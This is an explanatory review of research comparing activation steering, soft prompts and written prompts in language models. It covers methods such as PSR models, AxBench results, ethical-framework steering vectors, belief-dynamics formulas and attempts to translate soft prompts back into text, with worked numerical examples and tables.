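A plain steering vector would copy a prompt's effect at a given layer if the prompt moved every activation in the same direction and by the same distance. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the distances vary widely. In replies that a prompt had made sycophantic, the prompt's effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. The effect tended to be strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have become either more or less sycophantic.

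Suppose a prompt moves four successive tokens by 1, 1, 9 and 1 along a single direction. The constant steering vector with the smallest squared error moves every token by 3, which is three times as far as the prompt moves three of them and a third as far as it moves the other. Raising the strength to 9 would match the prompt's effect on the third token but move the others nine times as far as the prompt does, which may partly explain why strong steering often makes text incoherent.

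Heyman and Vandeputte's solution is to keep a single direction but learn how strongly to apply it at each token. Their Prompt Steering Replacement models, or PSR models, use the formula

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

where z is the direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b are learned. If w·h + b is −1 at one token and 3 at another, the first token gets no steering and the second gets three times the vector. This is loosely modelled on attention, where a token's own query helps determine how much it takes from the prompt.

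To train a PSR model for a trait, a language model first answers questions with a steering prompt. Incoherent replies and those where the prompt failed are discarded. The PSR model is then trained to bring the language model's unprompted activations on the remaining replies as close as possible to the prompted ones. Another version is trained to make the prompted replies more probable, without requiring the activations to match. Both versions learn only from replies where the prompt worked, so they could do better than the prompt on average.

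They tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Stronger steering usually strengthens the trait but makes the text less coherent, so they compared the methods at the coherence the prompt achieved. The table gives a judge model's average score for the traits, out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
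| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Token-specific strengths added 9 to 25 points when steering was applied at one layer. But steering at every layer made a bigger difference, and constant vectors then did about as well as PSR. The results therefore only partly support the idea that constant vectors fail because they treat all tokens alike. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens.

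They also measured how closely each method reproduced the prompted activations. They divided the error by the size of the prompt's effect, so a perfect copy scores 0 and no steering scores 1. From the tenth layer of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, PSR at every layer had a lower error than differently worded prompts for the same trait.

Rewording the prompt gives a helpful standard for near matches, because we would normally treat two wordings of an instruction as equivalent. By this measure, PSR was closer to the original prompt than a rewording was. The comparison favours PSR, though, because it was trained to minimise this kind of error and the rewordings weren't chosen for that purpose. The error was also measured on replies that the prompted model had already written. When a steered model writes its own reply, an early difference in wording can change the rest of the reply.

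Steering at one layer gave an error above 1 at that layer and below 1 in later layers. Steering can score above 1 even when it reduces the total squared error. In the example with four tokens, the constant vector's squared error is 48, compared with 84 for no steering. But if we divide each token's error by the size of the prompt's effect there and then average, the constant vector scores 1.67 and no steering scores 1, because the three tokens that the prompt barely changed dominate the constant vector's average.

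Steering can also closely copy a prompt's effect without showing how the prompt works. Constant vectors and PSR, both applied at every layer, came close to the same prompted activations, but their vectors at a given layer pointed in quite different directions.

### Instructions that don't fit one direction

Steering did less well on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether replies follow instructions such as writing in a certain language or avoiding commas. In Gemma-2-9B, the prompt succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. A trained constant vector at one layer scored 13.4%, barely more than the 11.4% with neither steering nor an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the overall strength at 1 in this test, so tuning it might have raised the constant vector's score. In the other three models, the best steering method came within four points of the prompt or beat it.

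Some of the instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write. A vector trained on "write several sections" can't specify that number as a prompt can. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the error in the activations, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce the prompt's effect. Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge that the method copies single instructions and can't yet replace a full system prompt.

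Combining the prompt with steering worked better than the prompt alone. In Mistral-7B, for example, adding PSR at one layer raised the success rate from 61.8% to 85.5%, although the coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. A better prompt might have achieved the same improvement without steering.

### Prompting and steering on AxBench

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares prompting with steering on a much wider range of concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte used two sets of 500 concepts, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gives each method's replies three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, for fluency and for answering the request. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

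| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| *From the original comparison* | | |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| *Later methods* | | |
| A better-trained single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
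| PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. HyperSteer uses another network to create an intervention from the request and a steering instruction.

In the original comparison, prompting was well ahead of every steering vector. PSR has since overtaken it, and so has HyperSteer by a small margin. In Gemma-2-2B, PSR scores higher than the prompt for expressing the concept (1.06 against 0.72) but lower for answering the request (1.43 against 1.76). A more insistent prompt might make a similar trade, so these scores don't show that text can't produce the same balance. PSR also had an advantage over the prompt because it learned from 72 example replies per concept, written by a stronger model.

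### Two ethical theories, nearly one vector

AxBench tests whether a vector brings out a concept, but a vector could do this by bringing out a broader category that includes the concept. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tests for this using two ethical theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the principle behind it. In act utilitarianism, it depends on how much the act improves or harms welfare. The two theories often give different reasons for the same decision.

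A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 on how well it applied Kantian deontology and, separately, utilitarianism. Xu and Sun define selectivity as the rise in the requested theory's score minus the rise in the other theory's score. In one case, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student or falsify evidence. The model's ordinary reply scored 0.83 for both theories. An instruction to apply Kantian deontology changed the scores to 1 for deontology and 0 for utilitarianism, so its selectivity was (1 − 0.83) − (0 − 0.83) = 1. The Kantian and utilitarian steering vectors each left both scores at 0.83, so their selectivity was zero.

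This was typical. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the instructions had an average selectivity between 0.74 and 0.98. In the main experiment, Xu and Sun built vectors in three ways and applied them at two strengths. For every combination, they could rule out an average selectivity as large as 1/12. In some cases, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same reply, word for word.

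The reason is that they built each vector by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply one of the theories. Both theory instructions differ from the neutral one in the same way, by asking for an ethical theory. For example, suppose the Kantian vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian vector is (4, −1), where the first coordinate represents applying some theory and the second represents which one. Then only 1/17 of each vector's squared length, or about 6%, depends on the choice of theory. In the real models, the share was 5% to 8%.

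One possible fix is to steer only along the direction that separates the theories. This recovered only about a tenth of the instructions' selectivity when the vector was as long as the natural difference between the prompted activations, about the same as a random vector as long as the original ones. Longer vectors recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the text became too incoherent or inaccurate. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have less in common, recovered a share in the same range at twice their natural length. How well a vector copies an instruction therefore depends on what the instruction has in common with its alternatives.

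### Copying the last token of the prompt

Xu and Sun tested whether the gap arises because an averaged vector is too crude or because changing one layer is not enough. They first added the exact difference that the instruction made to the last prompt token's activation at layer 20 in each case. This did no better than the averaged vectors. They then replaced that token's activation at every layer with the one it had under the instruction, and let the model write the reply without further changes.

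This reproduces the instruction's probabilities for the next token exactly, yet the reply recovered at most 10% of the instruction's selectivity, and at most 2% when the results for the two theories were averaged. For each model, between one and nine of the 16 prompts got exactly the same reply whichever theory's activations were copied.

Xu and Sun conclude that an instruction acts from its own token positions. The model can attend to the instruction's tokens again as it writes each word, and no single later token contains all the information in them. In the cheating example, the model's reply starts with "Decision:" with or without the instruction to be Kantian, so matching the first word is very weak evidence that an intervention will reproduce the reasoning that follows. To do what the prompt does, an intervention has to supply the information the model would get by attending to the instruction's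 positions, as prefix-tuning does.

Under thresholds set before the test, recovering at least half of the selectivity would point to the choice of layer as the problem, and recovering at most a tenth would point to the choice of position. So the result clearly favours position, but it doesn't show that only the instruction's own tokens matter. The instruction sometimes came before the description of the case, so the description's tokens could also have picked up information about the theory. Copying the cached keys and values at the instruction's tokens alone, and then at the description's tokens alone, would show how much each contributes.

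Xu and Sun's result is consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's, because Heyman and Vandeputte's most successful methods are trained, act at every layer and continue throughout the reply. Xu and Sun didn't test methods of this kind. Their result is also consistent with Zhu and Zhu's theorem that steering an existing token can sometimes match a prompt's effect on an attention head's output. The theorem guarantees that match only for certain queries, and a whole reply involves many more.

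The study's main limitation is its small number of cases, with eight for most experiments and 32 for the main result. All the main conclusions that were rechecked with a second judge model held, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first judge's.

### Examples and steering as changes in belief

Steering and prompting may still affect behaviour in related ways, even if they work differently inside the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both change how strongly the model believes in a hidden concept, such as having a psychopathic personality. In this account, examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability, which is the probability the model assigns it before seeing any evidence.

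Bayes' rule says that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior odds multiplied by how much better it explains the evidence than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples, the formula is

log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b represents the model's initial belief, a sets how much steering matters, and γ sets how much examples matter. If every example counted equally, the last term would be proportional to N. The exponent 1 − α makes later examples count for less, which fits earlier measurements of how models learn from long prompts.

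The steering term relies on the assumption that the model represents the concept as a direction. If the log odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, then adding m copies of a vector changes them by m times a fixed amount, whatever the activation was before.

For example, let a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 1/2, so the log odds are 2m − 4 + √N. Without steering (m = 0), the odds become even at 16 examples. They become even at 4 examples with m = 1 and at 36 with m = −1. At 4 examples, steering with m = 1 raises the probability of the concept from 12% to 50%.

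The formula can also convert steering strength into a number of examples. In this example, steering with m = 1 and no examples gives log odds of −2, the same as 4 examples without steering. If the formula is right, any positive steering strength has the same effect on this measure as some number of examples. Matching negative steering requires examples of the opposite behaviour, since a prompt can't contain fewer than zero examples.

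Bigelow and colleagues derive three predictions:

- The probability of answers that match the concept follows an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows.
- It also follows an S-shaped curve as the strength of steering grows.
- The two effects add up in the log odds, so we can predict the number of examples at which the concept becomes more likely than not for any strength of steering.

They tested the predictions on five unusual personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 questions asking whether it would say a certain statement, each with the persona's answer, and then answered a new one with yes or no. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The predicted and actual numbers of examples at the crossover point had a correlation of 0.97. The overall fit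 was about as good in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

The high correlations are good evidence that the effects add up, but weaker evidence that steering changes a prior. The formula requires only that steering shifts the log odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the examples, and we could equally describe this shift as a fixed amount of extra evidence. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples, so it may predict the reply to a particular prompt less well.

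The paper also reports limits to this account. When steering is strong, the probability of the persona's answer stops following the S-shaped curve and drifts back to 50%, even after many examples. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, the steering vectors had no clear effect.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength and measured the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They defined preference as the log ratio of the two probabilities, and utility as the log odds that the model gives either answer. As steering got stronger, preference at first rose linearly, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength increased.

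Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and strong steering reduces them to 0.3% and 0.1%. Preference stays the same because the ratio is still three to one, but utility falls from −0.4 to −5.5 because the model now almost always writes something else. A formula that predicts the odds between two answers can therefore be accurate even when most of the output has changed. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they changed the model's weights instead of its activations, so the curves aren't unique to steering.

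### Can both accounts be right?

Mishra and colleagues call the belief account "a useful abstraction" but object that steering and examples aren't equivalent inside the model. They compare the account with earlier attempts to show that learning from examples in a prompt is a form of gradient descent. Those attempts relied on idealised equivalences that later researchers found hard to reproduce.

The objection and Bigelow and colleagues' fits can both be right, because the objection is about state equivalence. The fits show only that steering and examples can have the same effect on the average probability of an answer, which is behavioural equivalence on a narrow measure.

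Bigelow and colleagues also suggest that examples and steering both move the model's activations towards the same concept vector. The fits don't test this because they use only the model's answers. Mishra and colleagues' experiment with examples may conflict with the claim, but it doesn't test it either, because it measured only total distance. A better test would be whether movement along the steering vector predicts how the model's answers change as the number of examples increases.

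Mishra and colleagues also describe steering as "a stronger control channel" than examples in a prompt, but reaching activations that text can't doesn't make steering better at controlling behaviour. A short instruction was far more selective between the two ethical theories than any vector Xu and Sun tried, and a user can ask for exactly three sections in a prompt without training a vector for the number three.

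## Does steering only the prompt's positions go beyond what text can do?

Steering only the prompt's positions almost always puts the model in a state that no text prompt produces, but nobody has shown that it can make a model behave in a way that no text prompt could. It works better than short written instructions on some tasks and worse on others. The theorems about when steering can copy a prompt's effect cover attention outputs, not whole replies.

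### What remains after steering stops

A text prompt affects the rest of the conversation through the keys and values it leaves in the cache. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, checked this by running a model on a passage of facts, saving the cache, and then loading that cache instead of the passage before a question. For all 700 questions, divided between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the answer was identical to the one the model gave with the passage in its prompt.

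Prompt-position steering acts in nearly the same way. Once the steering stops, it can affect later tokens only through the altered keys and values and the text the model has already written. The exception is that steering the last prompt token also directly changes the prediction of the reply's first token.

Even so, text can't produce the altered cache. Suppose we steer at layer 10. The first layer's keys and values don't change, and they depend only on the token at each position. Different tokens almost always have different keys and values there, so only the original prompt gives the same first-layer cache. But the original prompt gives unsteered keys and values in the later layers, so no text gives the whole steered cache. This rules out state equivalence, but as with ordinary steering, some text prompt may still produce the same reply.

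Pustovit also tried to use states that text can't produce. He recorded caches for examples of careful code, which checks for errors, and of careless code, then added the difference between the two to the cached values of a new prompt. On a scale from 0 to 9 for careful coding, this raised Qwen's score from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama's from 1.47 to 2.47. Putting examples in the prompt as text worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80. Steering harder didn't close the gap, and at a strength of 3, only 20% of Qwen's programs were syntactically valid.

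### How much one vector can change

A single steering vector has far fewer adjustable numbers than a soft prompt or a prefix. In a model with 30 layers, where every activation, key and value has 2,000 numbers, four soft-prompt positions have 8,000 adjustable numbers and four prefix positions have 480,000. A vector added to four prompt tokens at one layer has only 2,000, because all four tokens get the same vector.

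This doesn't make steering a special case of a soft prompt, because the vector enters at a middle layer and there may be no input vectors that produce the same activations there. Steering also changes the activations of tokens that the model already attends to, so it can make one content token more important relative to the others, whereas a prefix reduces a head's attention to all content tokens by the same factor.

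One vector can also hold a lot of information. In *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, Bao (2026) mentions an experiment in which a single vector memorised up to 2,000 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The main constraint is that the same vector has to work at every steered position, in every attention head, and for every later token that attends to those positions.

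### Merging two tokens into one

Zhu and Zhu study when steering an existing token has the same effect on a head's output as adding a prompt token. We can see how this works by returning to the head whose two content tokens have weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 4. Adding a token with weight 1 and value 10 raised the output from 2 to 4. We can get the same output without the extra token by steering the second token so that it has weight 2 and value 7:

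(2×1 + 2×7)/4 = 4

The steered token now has the same effect as two tokens. Its weight is the sum of their weights, 1 + 1 = 2, and its value is their weighted average, (1×4 + 1×10)/2 = 7.

One vector r has to make both changes. Let h be the activation of the token we steer and hₚ that of the prompt token, with weights a and aₚ. Zhu and Zhu use

r = aₚ/(a + aₚ) · (hₚ − h) + c·z

The first term moves the activation part of the way towards the prompt token's activation (halfway in the example). This gives the right value, because a head computes values by multiplying activations by a matrix. The second term uses a direction z that the value matrix sends to zero, so it doesn't change the value. If z changes the attention score for the current query, we can choose c to give the right weight. In the example, the weight has to double, so the score must rise by ln 2, or about 0.69.

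The theorem's only condition on the head is that such a direction exists, which is probably easy to meet. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and values have 128, the value matrix sends at least 3,968 dimensions to zero, and at least one direction among them very likely affects the score.

### When a later token has a different query

The vector is designed for one query, but every later token has its own query. Suppose the next query gives the two content tokens weights of 3 and 2 and the prompt token a weight of 2, and steering still doubles the second content token's weight. The prompted output is (3×1 + 2×4 + 2×10)/7 and the steered output is (3×1 + 4×7)/7. Both equal 31/7, so the outputs still match.

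Now suppose a query gives weights of 1, 2 and 1. The merged value would have to be (2×4 + 1×10)/3 = 6, but steering has fixed it at 7. If steering still doubles the second token's weight, the head outputs (1×1 + 4×7)/5 = 5.8, whereas the prompt gives 4.75. The outputs would match only if steering happened to change that token's weight from 2 to 5/3.

In general, the match still holds for a new query if two things stay the same: the ratio between the weights of the prompt token and the unsteered token, and the factor by which steering multiplies the steered token's weight. Each depends only on the query's component along one direction, so a 128-dimensional query can change freely in at least 126 dimensions. But the set of queries that meet both conditions has zero volume, so nearly every new query will be at least slightly outside it.

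Zhu and Zhu prove that the error is at most a constant times the query's distance from this set, and never more than the largest gap between two of the original values. For the query with weights 1, 2 and 1, the bound is about 2.4 and the actual error is 1.05.

These theorems show how to find a vector that copies a given prompt token. To show that text can copy steering, we would have to find a token that copies a given vector, which is harder. For example, suppose steering changes the second token's weight from 1 to 3 and its value from 4 to 6. To match this, we would have to add a prompt token with weight 2 and value 7, because (1×4 + 2×7)/3 = 6, but the vocabulary may not contain one. If steering reduces the second token's weight, the added token would need a negative weight, which is impossible. Some other token might give the same output for one query, but this construction doesn't provide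 it.

### Longer prompts, more heads and more layers

For any single query, one vector can match a prompt of any length, whether we add it to one token or several. But each extra token can remove one direction in which the query is free to change. With one steered token and a 20-token prompt, the query may be free to change in only 107 of its 128 dimensions. With a 127-token prompt, it may not be free to change at all, so the theorem guarantees a match only for the original query.

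Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples in the open model OLMo 3 7B, with the normalisation and position encoding that their proofs leave out. They fitted a vector to copy a four-token prompt for one query, then changed the query. The error was very small when the new query stayed in the matching set and grew as the query moved away from that set. Errors also tended to grow with longer prompts and more steered tokens, so adding the same vector to more tokens doesn't make it copy the prompt more reliably.

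A layer also has many heads, and the same vector has to work in all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads where no single vector works in both. Each token's activation is a pair of numbers (x, y). The first head uses x as the value and eʸ as the weight, and the second uses y as the value and eˣ as the weight. The context has one other token, with weight 1 and value 0 in both heads.

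If the token we can steer and the prompt token are both at (−1, −1), each head outputs about −0.42 with the prompt. Steering can match this in either head separately. But making x more negative makes the token's value in the first head more negative and reduces its weight in the second, while making y more negative does the same with the heads swapped. No single steering vector can bring both outputs below about −0.28.

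In a real layer, another matrix combines the heads' outputs, so errors in different heads can sometimes cancel. The combined output has as many numbers as the steering vector, so counting dimensions doesn't rule out a match for one query, but nothing guarantees one. Later layers make matching harder because their queries and keys depend on what earlier layers did, so a match in one head is far from a match across the whole model.

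### One steered token against a one-line instruction

Zhu and Zhu also tested how brief steering affects behaviour, using ordinary difference-of-means vectors instead of the vectors from their proof. They call the two kinds of vector highly correlated in the main text but describe only a partial alignment in the appendix. The experiments therefore test whether brief steering works, but they don't test whether the theorem explains the effect.

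They used two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One-token steering changed activations only at the last prompt token, and five-token steering also changed them at the first four tokens of the reply. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment, writing politely, ending a math solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain-text answer.

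Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering the whole reply gave, and the models usually did better on general knowledge or mathematics questions. One reason this can work is that stronger steering at one position can partly replace weaker steering at several. For example, suppose an attention head gives one steered token a quarter of its attention to the steered positions and another token three quarters. Steering only the first token at four times the strength adds the same amount to the head's output as steering both, as long as the attention weights barely change.

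Steering gave stronger control than prompting on safety and plain-text answers, while prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, which the plain-text instruction has to overcome.

This is weak evidence that steering can do something text can't, because the prompts were very basic. The whole safety prompt was "Respond safely. Refuse harmful requests and do not provide harmful assistance." The plain-text prompt asked for plain text but didn't tell the model to avoid boxes. For steering, however, the researchers tried nine layers and at least four strengths on 50 tuning examples and kept the best combination. Beating these untuned prompts doesn't show that steering beats every possible prompt, and even a long search could miss a prompt that works.

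The vectors for answer formats also came from text. Zhu and Zhu made them by subtracting the average activation without the formatting instruction from the average with it. Steering with such a vector strengthens part of the instruction's effect, so a more emphatic instruction might achieve the same result.

Steering a single token that precedes a long solution can change even how the solution's last line is written. The model may keep attending to that token's altered keys and values, or the steering may change the first few words, which then influence the rest. In one example, the steered model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse.

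If the effect depends mainly on the first words of the response, text should often be able to copy it, since a few prompt tokens can usually make a fairly likely next token the most likely one. Zhu and Zhu didn't separate the two explanations, but a follow-up could restore the original keys and values after the first few words and check whether the behaviour continues. The answer probably varies between behaviours. A refusal may need only the right opening, whereas Xu and Sun found that copying an instruction's effect on the last prompt token transferred very little of the ethical reasoning the instruction produced.

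Belitsky and colleagues tested a less constrained intervention, which adds separate vectors to the keys and values at every layer, but still at only one position. They used it to encourage step-by-step reasoning in six models on four benchmarks. It scored higher than a prompt asking for such reasoning in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, including all six models on science questions but only two on arithmetic.

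### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

A vector trained for this purpose might do better than a difference of means. Bao, Li and colleagues trained vectors to make replies mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026). They learned each vector's direction and strength together, and usually added it to only four or eight prompt tokens, half at the beginning and half at the end.

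The table compares their best prompt-position vectors with written prompts and with vectors applied throughout the prompt and reply. For each model, the first number is the AxBench score, out of 2. The second is the same kind of score on mathematics problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, and the third is accuracy on those problems.

| Model and test | Written prompt | Steering the prompt only | Steering throughout |
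|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, AxBench | 0.698 | 0.803 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-2B, long prompts | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | 61.0% | 50.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AxBench | 1.075 | 0.905 | 0.886 |
| Gemma-2-9B, long prompts | 1.33 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 88.6% | 66.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AxBench | 1.060 | 1.102 | 0.982 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, long prompts | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
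| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 93.4% | 79.2% | 6.9% |

On AxBench, steering only the prompt's positions did better than the written prompt in two of the three models. With long prompts, the written prompt did better every time, often by a wide margin. The written prompt also lowered the models' math scores the least, from unsteered scores of 79%, 93% and 97%. Steering only the prompt's positions lowered them much less than steering throughout, which left the models barely able to solve the problems.

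Steering more of the prompt didn't solve this. In an earlier test on ten concepts with Qwen2.5-32B, steering every prompt token instead of four raised the score for expressing the concept from 1.33 to 1.58. But the best overall score fell from 1.16 to 0.88 because the replies were less fluent or less relevant.

The trained vectors did have one clear advantage over the written prompts. When Bao and colleagues added text to the user's request telling the model to leave the concept out, steering remained more effective than prompting. But they reused their earlier written prompts, and a prompt that told the model which instruction to follow if two conflicted might have worked better.

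Bao and colleagues say that ordinary steering vectors can't easily be converted for use on a few prompt tokens, because the best directions are different. This seems to conflict with Zhu and Zhu, who used difference-of-means vectors successfully on a single token. The tasks may explain the difference. Refusal and politeness are broad behaviours that a chat model already shows, whereas in AxBench the model has to bring specific content into unrelated answers.

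### What a fairer comparison would need

In a chat model, the tokens at the very start and end of the prompt mostly come from the chat template, not the user. Bao uses this to explain why a more flexible method, whose change can depend on the activation, learned almost the same direction as a plain vector.

Steering the tokens at the start of the prompt is equivalent to replacing them with a fixed prefix, although one with much less freedom than prefix-tuning allows. These tokens can't attend to anything after them, so their steered keys and values are the same whatever the user writes. Only the steered tokens at the end can carry information about the user's request.

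So better results than a written prompt may come from training rather than from steering itself. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that soft prompts trained for particular behaviours also outperformed written instructions, as well as the other steering methods in its tests, without any change to the model's internal activations.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train a steering vector, a soft prompt and a string of real tokens on the same example replies, then compare them on new requests. Bao and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with soft prompts or prefixes. Their vectors, like Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR models, also learned from example replies that the written prompt didn't have. Comparing the output probabilities for each token would also help, since similar scores don't establish functional equivalence.

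Akar's search for text that imitates a steering vector comes closest to this. Applying it to vectors that outperform written prompts would show whether it can find text that works as well as those vectors.

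## Can a soft prompt or steering vector be translated back into text?

Researchers can often roughly describe what a soft prompt or steering vector does, and can sometimes find text with a similar effect. But no method so far reliably turns either one into text that has the same effect on new inputs.

A translation can have three goals: to reproduce the vectors themselves, to reproduce their effect on the model, or to describe that effect to a person. Suppose a soft prompt makes a model answer in German. The instruction "Please answer in German" might reproduce its effect. The sentence "These vectors change the language of the reply" describes the effect but would probably do little as a prompt. Text can reproduce the vectors only if each one is exactly the embedding of some token, which trained vectors almost never are. Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover text from steered activations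 with SIPIT, but the method failed at the first token. The realistic goals are therefore to reproduce the effect or to describe it accurately.

### Reading off the nearest tokens

The simplest method, nearest-token projection, replaces each vector in a soft prompt with the token whose embedding is closest to it, usually measured by the dot product. For example, if "cat" has the embedding (2, 0) and "dog" has (0, 2), the vector (3, 1) has a dot product of 6 with "cat" and 2 with "dog", so it projects to "cat". The vector (3, −50) also projects to "cat", even though the model may respond to it completely differently. Infinitely many vectors project to each token, and the differences between them are lost in the projection.

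Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how serious this is by training soft prompts to do one task while projecting to text about something else. They minimised

ℓ(p) + γ‖p − e(t)‖² / L

where p is the soft prompt, ℓ(p) is its loss on the task, t is the text they wanted it to project to, e(t) is that text's embeddings, and L is the number of tokens. With γ = 0, this is ordinary soft-prompt training. A larger γ keeps the soft prompt closer to the chosen text, and they used 0.01 for their main results.

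The model was GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, so the scores are now of historical interest. It performed five text classification tasks. The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to these tasks and consisted of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages from a large collection of text.

| Task | Accuracy of an ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy when it projects to unrelated text | Word overlap with the chosen text |
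|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On every task but the last, the soft prompt lost at most 2% of its accuracy and projected to at least 94% of the chosen words. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy while projecting word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as usual while projecting to a line of computer code. A soft prompt for recognising sentiment can even project to text that contradicts its task, such as an instruction to reverse the sentiment.

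Khashabi and colleagues also trained soft prompts to project to correct descriptions of their tasks. These lost about as much accuracy as those projecting to irrelevant text, so being close to the right words gave no advantage.

They suggest that this happens because a soft prompt enters before the first layer, and every later layer can amplify small differences in it. A vector can therefore stay in the region that projects to "cat" and still have almost any effect. Consistent with this, the accuracy loss on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest. Very short soft prompts were harder to match to the chosen text, and with only four positions the overlap fell below 60%.

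The same projected text is compatible with many different tasks, so we can't learn the task by reading it. The soft prompts in this experiment had special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary ones project to misleading sentences. Ordinary soft prompts usually project to tokens that seem irrelevant, and those tokens don't work as prompts. Akar trained 20 soft-prompt vectors to imitate a steering vector for answering in German, and they succeeded on at least 93% of test prompts in both models tested. When Akar replaced the vectors with their nearest tokens, the model never answered in German.

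### Searching over real tokens

A more promising approach is to test real tokens throughout the search instead of converting to them at the end. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method of this kind called PEZ:

1. Start with a sequence of vectors copied from the embeddings of real tokens.
2. Find the nearest real token to each vector, but keep the vectors too.
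3. Run the model on the real tokens, and calculate how small changes to their embeddings would affect the loss.
4. Use this gradient to adjust the stored vectors, not the token embeddings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then output the nearest tokens.

The stored vectors let small steps add up. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, two tokens sit at 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves 0.2 to the right. A method that starts at 0 and rounds to the nearest token after each step returns to 0 every time. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, so it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1.

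PEZ looks for text that does the same task as a soft prompt, so it aims for behavioural equivalence as measured by accuracy. It isn't really a translation method, because it never takes a trained soft prompt as input. Wen and colleagues used it to find ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Large, and compared these with a soft prompt and with prompts from two methods that keep only the nearest tokens after each step.

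| Prompt | Film reviews | News topics | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template only | 80.8% | 58.3% | Not reported |
| AutoPrompt, nearest tokens only | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| FluentPrompt, nearest tokens only | 88.3% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 76.9% | 87.8% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

On film reviews and news, PEZ improved on the template alone by a little over half as much as the soft prompt did. The gap was smaller with very little training data. When there were four examples per news topic and a three-token prompt after the article, PEZ scored 74% and the soft prompt 80%.

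These scores may understate what text can do, because finding the best prompt can be NP-complete. They are also dated. Current models follow instructions far better than GPT-2 did, so a plain instruction might now do as well as a soft prompt on tasks this simple.

The prompts were hard to read, even though the search penalised improbable text. One prompt for film reviews was "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay." It contains relevant words, but nobody could use it to predict exactly what the model would do.

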